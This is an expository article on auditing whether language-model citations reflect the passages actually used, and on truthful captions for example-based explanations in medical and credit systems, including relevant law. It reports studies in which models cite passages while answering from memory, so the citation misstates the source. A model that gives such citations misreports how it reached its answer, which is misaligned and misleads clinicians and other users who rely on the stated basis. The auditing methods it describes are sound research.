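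Khan and Bhuyan measured how often a citation follows planted words, which isn't quite the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. The model may well have used the Ledger article the first time. A citation that does not change can also be post-rationalised, since a model answering from memory could still pick the passage that best supports its answer. The true share could therefore be higher or lower. They also point out that the instructions told the model to answer only from the passages, so citing a passage that contains the planted words might count as following instructions. They have not checked by hand how often this reading applies.

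### Rewarding correct answers

The developers of the three agents trained them with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program compares the final answer with a known correct one and rewards a match. In Khan and Bhuyan's tests, none of the agents was reliably better than the original model at using its sources properly. Eleven of the twelve differences were not statistically significant, and the other was an increase of 3 points for R-Search on RAGTruth.

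The study was large enough to detect a change of about 7 points, which would halve the rate on NQ, but not to rule out smaller improvements. The test also didn't allow the agents to run their own searches, as they had learned to do. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model. Still, the lack of improvement isn't surprising, because a correct answer earns the same reward whichever passage the model cites.

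Rewarding faithfulness directly seems more promising. *Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used another language model to judge whether an agent's reasoning followed from the text it had just retrieved. On questions that require several steps, Search-R1's reasoning passed only 56% of the time. An agent trained with additional rewards for faithful reasoning improved on this measure by around 14%, and its answers also became more accurate. The study tested reasoning, and the results might differ for citations.

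Khan and Bhuyan suggest penalising a model in training whenever its citation follows planted words. But their test always puts those words at the end of a passage, so a model could avoid the penalty by learning to ignore stray words there, without becoming faithful.

### Testing a single answer

An auditor who can change the passages can run a similar test on one answer. The auditor should first repeat the paracetamol question with nothing changed, because many systems vary their answers at random. If the answer or citation differs between these identical runs, each version of the test needs several runs. The auditor should also use a copy of the system, since one step puts a false dose into the guideline.

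| Change to the passages | Result | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Remove passage 2 | The model gives another dose or declines to answer | The answer depended on passage 2 |
| Remove passage 2 | "4 grams", citing another passage with that dose | Little, because either passage could have supplied the answer |
| Remove passage 2 | "4 grams", with no passage that gives the dose | The model can answer from memory, but may have used passage 2 the first time |
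| Replace 4 grams with 3 grams everywhere | "3 grams [2]" | The model takes the dose from the passages |
| Replace 4 grams with 3 grams everywhere | "4 grams [2]" | The dose came from memory, and the citation misstates its source |
| Replace 4 grams with 3 grams everywhere | Both doses, with a warning about the guideline | The model read the passage and noticed a conflict |
| Copy "4 grams" into an unrelated passage | The citation moves there | The citation follows the wording |
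| Copy "4 grams" into an unrelated passage | The citation stays at passage 2 | The citation resists stray words, but may still be post-rationalised |

The auditor can also move all of passage 2 to fifth place. The citation should then change to [5], and the answer should stay the same.

Removing passages is easy, but the results are often hard to interpret. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, asked a model whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model answered correctly and cited exactly the two documents that the benchmark lists as evidence. They removed each of the ten retrieved documents in turn and scored how much the answer's wording and citations changed. By their criteria, one of the cited documents had little influence on the answer, while seven uncited ones influenced it.

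This example is weaker than it looks. The average score was 0.97 out of 1, so even the lowest-scoring document can't have been far below 0.7. Removing almost any document changed most of the wording, and documents were labeled "low influence" only relative to the others. An auditor should therefore check whether the dose changed and ignore rewording. Faizan and Alharthi also point out that an unchanged answer doesn't prove that a document had no effect. Removing it might lower the probability of the model's chosen word from 90% to 60% without changing the text.

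Replacing the fact gives clearer results because it makes the passages and the model's memory disagree. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) did this with six open models in *Cited but Unused*, mostly by changing dates. When they changed the founding date of the Seljuk Empire to 1866 in the passages, the model still gave the correct date, 1037, and cited two passages for it. When they changed the date of the first iPhone to 1967, the model repeated the false date, so its answer was wrong but its citation was faithful.

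Across the six models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers that could be classified kept the original value. Among the four larger models, between 89% and 100% of these answers from memory included a citation. The rate generally rose with size within one family of models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The study did not cover the much larger commercial models, where the rate may not continue to rise.

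Anyone who copies this method should edit the passages' titles as well as their text. Abbas and colleagues at first left the titles unchanged, so a model could read the true date in a heading and appear to be using memory. When they edited the titles too, one model's rate of apparent memory use fell from 18.7% to 8.2%. The same model kept the original date more often when the change was larger, 4.6% of the time when they moved dates by two to five years and 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. Rejecting an absurd date is sensible, so the auditor should choose a plausible false value, such as 3 grams rather than 40.

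Abbas and colleagues also compared ways to detect answers from memory that need less computation. Methods based on removing one passage at a time scored from 0.54 to 0.67, where guessing would score 0.5. Programs that check whether a passage supports a claim did no better than guessing, even though the edited passages contradicted the answers from memory, which should have made those answers easier to detect. Detection is harder in ordinary use, because the passage and the model's memory usually agree and there is no contradiction to find.

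Asking the question without any passages isn't a reliable shortcut either, because a model that knows an answer may still take it from a passage. One model could produce the right value unaided for 220 of the claims, but it followed the edited passage for 191 of those when given one.

### Tracing an answer to training text

If the dose came from the model's memory, the next step is to trace it to the training text. Text-matching tools search for documents that resemble the answer. Influence methods use the model's gradients to predict which documents changed its output. Both need access to the training data.

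Liu, Blanton and colleagues built OLMoTrace to match an answer against the entire training data of the open model OLMo, which is 4.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). In about 4.5 seconds, it finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in that data, keeps the rarer ones, and shows up to ten documents containing each. The researchers warn users not to treat these documents as causes of the answer, or even as citations for it.

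Exact matching can miss the source when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace, which uses exact matching, on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points below a rival method on longer snippets. Exact matching can also find matches in the less important parts of an answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to a model's moral judgements and found that 86% of the words that matched training text were in the model's reasoning and only about 1% were in the judgement itself.

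Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, compared a text search method, BM25, with influence estimates for about 5,400 facts. They searched all 365 million passages in the training data of a model with 8 billion parameters. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. It needs no access to the model, and *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) had already used it as a baseline.

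| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability after one training step on a retrieved passage |
|---|---|---|
| Text search | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Influence estimates | 51.5% | 2.11% |

For almost half of the facts, none of the ten passages ranked most influential contained the fact. But training on those passages moved the model more than twice as much as training on the ones from text search. The training test probably favours influence estimates somewhat, because both rely on gradients at the end of training. Still, a passage can plausibly help a model without containing the answer. For example, the top passage for a question about a Dutch man's native language gave his birthplace as Amsterdam.

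*Under the Influence* found a similar gap in smaller models trained on Wikipedia. For a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France", only 19% of the ten most influential sentences named both Paris and France, and 66% named just one of them. The study also retrained the model without the sentences most closely tied to the facts it had learned. Of roughly 660 such facts, the retrained model got 261 wrong and still got about 400 right. Some of the right answers may have been good guesses, since the test offered a list of possible answers. Even so, finding a sentence that states a fact doesn't show that the model needed that sentence to get the fact right.

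These studies compare each method's results with the facts, so they don't show what share of passages both methods found. The size of the gap also depends on the model and the test. Chang and colleagues found that influential passages were more likely to state the fact as models grew and trained for longer. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that text search is better than gradient methods at finding the source of a fact on some benchmarks and worse on others.

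### When support found afterwards is useful

If a pharmacist only wants to know whether 4 grams is right, a current guideline can settle the question even if a search tool found it after the model had answered. Whether the guideline is reliable and applies to the patient matters more here than whether the citation is faithful.

As with similar past cases, though, the search must be able to find evidence against the answer. A search for "paracetamol 4 grams" will tend to return pages that mention 4 grams. A search for the original question is more likely to find a page that gives a lower limit, and the system should show that page if it finds one.

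Training text needs extra care as evidence because it isn't independent of the model. If the model learned a wrong dose from an internet forum, OLMoTrace might find the forum post, and the match would look like confirmation. Liu, Blanton and colleagues suggest checking facts with the tool by opening the matched document and judging its source. For example, a user checking when Seattle's Space Needle was built can often follow a link to the original web page. Training data also stops at some date, so a live search is better for a dose limit that may have changed.

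To find out whether the system will follow the hospital's next guideline, the hospital has to change the dose in a test copy of the guideline and see whether the system's answer changes too. Checking one answer afterwards doesn't show this.

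## Telling users where the examples come from

A radiologist who sees an old X-ray under the word "pneumonia" will assume that it influenced the prediction, much as the pharmacist assumes that "4 grams [2]" came from passage 2. The system's builder knows whether the X-ray influenced the prediction and can say so in a caption. The right wording depends on how the system found the example.

| Source of the example | A truthful caption | A misleading caption |
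|---|---|---|
| The predictor used it | "The model labels an X-ray by its 15 closest past cases. Here, 8 had pneumonia and 7 did not. This is one of the 8." | "The model found the same signs of pneumonia in this patient." |
| It lies near the new case in the predictor's representation | "By the prediction model's own measurements, this is the closest past case of pneumonia. It may not look similar to you." | "The model predicted pneumonia because of this patient." |
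| A separate search found it | "A separate search tool picked this from past cases of pneumonia. It does not show why the model predicted pneumonia." | "The AI found this similar case." |
| A person chose it | "A radiologist chose this as a typical case of pneumonia, not as a match for your patient." | "A similar past case." |

When a product uses one model to make predictions and another to find similar cases, captions should name the two separately. "The AI found this similar case" is literally true, but radiologists have no reason to suspect that there are two models, so they will take "the AI" to mean the one that made the prediction.

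The first misleading caption would be wrong even for a predictor that compares cases, because a short distance between two X-rays doesn't show which signs they share.

Some systems find the 20 pneumonia cases nearest to the patient in the prediction model's representation, then use a similarity model to choose one. A truthful caption would be "This is one of the 20 past pneumonia cases closest to your patient by the prediction model's measurements. It was chosen because it is easy to compare with your patient."

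A caption can't do much about a misleading layout. An image directly beneath "Pneumonia, 71%" looks like support for the prediction, even with a caption explaining that it came from a separate search. Cases from such a search belong in their own panel, which covers every diagnosis and opens only when the radiologist requests it.

### When the faithful example looks wrong

Suppose a woman with a broken hip has a chest X-ray taken in bed with a portable machine. Her lungs are clear, but the predictor gives pneumonia a probability of 71%. Most of the portable X-rays in its training data came from pneumonia patients who were too ill to walk to the scanner, and nobody at the hospital knows yet that it has learned to rely on traces of the portable machine.

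A similarity model limited to pneumonia cases would find a woman with the same build and posture as the patient and a faint haze in one lung. The radiologist might look again at her own patient and persuade herself that she can see a haze there too. The predictor's nearest pneumonia case is a much larger man who looks nothing like the patient. He has a dense white patch in one lung and was also X-rayed in bed.

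The builder could show the man's X-ray with a warning. The similarity model can estimate whether a person would find the match strange, so the system would warn the radiologist whenever that model places the predictor's nearest case far from the patient.

The warning's usefulness depends on how often it appears with wrong predictions. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 past pneumonia predictions with known outcomes, 900 right and 100 wrong, and the warning would have appeared with 360 of the right ones and 70 of the wrong ones.

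| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 360 | 70 | 16% |
| No warning | 540 | 30 | 5% |

The screen could then read, "When the closest case looks this different, about 1 in 6 pneumonia predictions has been wrong." If the warning had instead appeared for 40% of both groups, 10% of predictions would be wrong with or without it. That warning would make radiologists doubt correct predictions for no reason, and the builder should leave it out.

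The hospital could also show the nearest case from each diagnosis, still using the predictor's representation. For the woman with the broken hip, the nearest normal case might be another patient X-rayed in bed, with clear lungs. The radiologist can then see that her patient's lungs look like the normal ones. She may also notice that all three X-rays came from a portable machine, although nothing on the screen points this out. If the hospital hides the prediction until she has decided, this becomes neutral selection.

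Showing two images at equal size can make the evidence look evenly balanced even when one case is much closer than the other. Raw distances such as 1.3 and 1.5 mean little to a radiologist. Ranks are easier to understand: "The closest pneumonia case ranks 1st among all past X-rays, and the closest normal case ranks 3rd."

The system can also report how the neighbours divide. Say that 12 of the patient's 20 nearest cases had pneumonia and 8 were normal. Many people would read this as a 60% chance of pneumonia, but half of the archive consists of pneumonia cases. On a ward where one patient in ten has pneumonia, the odds are

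$$\frac{12}{8}\times\frac{0.1}{0.9} = \frac{1}{6}$$

or a probability of about 14%. This assumes that the ward's pneumonia and normal X-rays otherwise resemble those in the archive, and the portable machine makes that doubtful. The screen should at least give the archive's mix beside the count.

The count can also look too decisive if the archive contains the training images. Training moved those images towards others with the same label, so all 20 of the cases nearest a patient may be pneumonia even when her prediction is wrong. Counting only cases that the predictor did not train on should be more reliable. In Liu and colleagues' collection, this restriction would leave about 1,270 X-rays to search.

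Finally, the system could show no example. If it just left a blank space, the radiologist might not notice it or might think the search had failed. Hiding only the strange matches would also mislead radiologists about the predictor. In the table above, they would see examples for the 570 predictions without a warning and none for the other 430. Every example they saw would look sensible, so they might reasonably conclude that the predictor compares patients much as they do. It would be better to show the message "The closest pneumonia case by the model's measurements does not look like this patient", with a button to display the case.

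For most diagnostic screens, the nearest case from each diagnosis and the count seem the best combination, because both can reveal evidence against the prediction. Two images are also much quicker to compare than the 28 in the skin-lesion study.

### Whether a caption changes what people do

A truthful caption might leave people just as likely to accept a wrong prediction. They may not read it, or they may read it and still find the picture convincing. The experiments on examples described earlier did not vary the caption while keeping the image the same, so they can't show whether a truthful caption helps.

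A line of text can matter. In the hotel-review study, people did much better when the screen also gave the classifier's accuracy. But accuracy directly indicates how far to trust the classifier, while users who read "A separate search tool picked this" have to work out what that implies.

A direct test would show two groups the same wrong predictions with the same images from a similarity model. One group would see the caption "The AI found this similar case" and the other would see the truthful caption. Detecting a 10-point difference in acceptance would again take about 390 independent judgements per group. Afterwards, the researchers should ask everyone whether the prediction model had used the image. If the group shown the truthful caption answers correctly but accepts as many wrong predictions as the other group, the caption has corrected their belief without making them less likely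 to accept errors. It would still be worth keeping because it is accurate, but the hospital would need another safeguard against overreliance.

### What to log and recheck

If the woman with the broken hip receives antibiotics she doesn't need, the hospital will want to know what the radiologist saw. Running the search again may not show this, because the models or the archive may have changed. For every prediction, the system should record:

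- the versions of the predictor, similarity model and archive
- the predicted label and its probability
- which cases appeared, in what order, and their ranks in the predictor's representation
- the exact caption and any warning
- the radiologist's decision and, later, the confirmed diagnosis

The hospital can use the last item to calculate how often radiologists accept wrong predictions in real use. When someone reopens a patient's file, the system should show the original example with its date. Showing a new example would wrongly suggest that the radiologist had seen it.

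| What changed | What can go wrong | What to recheck |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor | The archive still holds the old representations, or most examples change although the labels don't | Rebuild the archive, compare old and new examples, and recalculate the error rates behind any warning |
| The similarity model | Accuracy tests still pass because the predictions are unchanged, but the examples become more convincing | How often it finds a convincing match for right and wrong predictions |
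| The archive | A larger archive makes a convincing match easier to find | The minimum similarity and the mix of diagnoses |
| The screen | A small display cuts off the second sentence of a caption | Every caption, on every device |

An update to the similarity model is the easiest to miss, because a team that tests only the predictor would see no change even if every example on the screen were new.

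The team should keep a fixed set of past patients for these checks, including as many known mistakes as it can find. For Liu and colleagues' collection, the 85 or so mistakes from training five predictors would be a good start. After an update, a radiologist can compare the old and new screens for these patients. If the new examples make the mistakes look more reasonable, the team should investigate before releasing the update, even if overall accuracy has risen.

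### When the law requires the actual reasons

Some laws entitle people to know the real basis of a decision, which a similar case found afterwards may not show. The clearest rules concern credit. In the United States, Regulation B requires a lender that refuses credit to disclose its principal reasons. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, these reasons must accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored". When a scoring system led to the refusal, the lender may cite only factors in that system and must include every principal one, even one the applicant would find puzzling, such as the age of a car.

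The commentary doesn't mention retrieved cases, but how it would apply to them seems fairly clear. Suppose a model refuses an applicant mainly because of a short time at the current address, and a separate search finds three past defaulters with similar incomes. A notice that gave income as the reason would be inaccurate. Citing the neighbours that the predictor itself used would probably not be enough either, because "you resemble a past defaulter" doesn't identify a factor.

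Lenders may compare an applicant with others to choose the reasons they give. One method the commentary accepts is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who barely passed. That comparison uses the lender's own scores, so it remains connected to the decision.

The examples found by a separate search can also become part of the decision. If a score falls in a grey area and a loan officer then refuses the application, the reasons the lender gives must come from both the score and the officer's review. An officer who refused because the applicant looked so similar to the three defaulters would have used those examples, even though the model had not. The lender would then have to disclose the factors in the applicant's record that the officer reviewed, and might find it hard to defend a refusal based on other people's records.

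The commentary remains in place, although the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page shows that the agency withdrew two circulars on refusal notices in May 2025, including one about complex algorithms. The agency also amended Regulation B with effect from July 2026, but the main changes listed in the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concern discrimination and special credit programmes, not refusal notices.

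European data protection law led to a similar result in a dispute over a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. An operator refused a customer, known as CK, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The company also had to explain how the actual assessment differed from the result it had given her.

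The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to explain how much different personal data would have changed the result.

The ruling doesn't address the use of similar cases as explanations, but a case from an unrelated model would not describe the procedure the company applied. The company could still show such a case as an illustration if it also gave the real explanation. An example can also raise a privacy problem because it is usually someone else's record. If a company believes an explanation contains other people's protected data or a trade secret, it must give that information to the authority or court, which decides how much the applicant may see.

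This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. It usually wouldn't cover a diagnosis that a radiologist makes after considering a prediction, but excluding the diagnosis would be harder to justify if she accepted every prediction without looking at the X-ray.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act has separate duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Under the current text, given on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, these systems must be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Their instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear". Where applicable, they must describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. They must also cover software updates and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret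 logs.

Article 13 doesn't require a system to show examples, and it doesn't explicitly require an explanation to reflect the predictor's internal workings. But instructions that presented a separate model's examples as the basis for the prediction would hardly be correct. A careful builder would name the model that finds the examples and explain what radiologists can and can't infer from them. The instructions go to the hospital, and the radiologist may never read them, so the caption still matters.

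Article 86 entitles people affected by certain decisions to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

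If an employer rejects a candidate because of a model's score but explains the decision with past candidates found by a separate search, the explanation leaves out the score's role. If the recruiter also looked at those past candidates before deciding, the explanation should probably mention both the score and the search. Article 86 doesn't directly address either situation.

Neither article has much practical effect yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 13, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. Medical devices come under Annex I, so the later date would probably apply to a chest X-ray system, and Article 86 would not cover it. The regulation did not postpone Article 86, but the European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), which discussed the proposed delay, explained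 that the article has no practical effect until the rules classifying systems as high-risk apply.

Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Replacing the predictor might well count as a significant change. It is less clear whether replacing only the similarity model would, even though that could change every example a radiologist sees.

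### Letting clinicians review the basis

In the US, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts some decision-support software from being classed as a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has issued guidance on this exemption. One condition is that the software is meant to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations. The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, so a chest X-ray predictor can't qualify, whatever examples it shows.

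The condition matters more for a system that recommends a drug from a patient's notes and test results. If the system displayed three similar patients found by a separate model, a doctor could review those patients without learning the basis for the recommendation. The relevant guideline and the test results that led to the recommendation would be much more useful. Similar patients could still help the doctor form an independent opinion, especially if the search also returned patients who did badly on the drug. But the exemption also depends on whether the doctor can review the basis for the software's recommendation.
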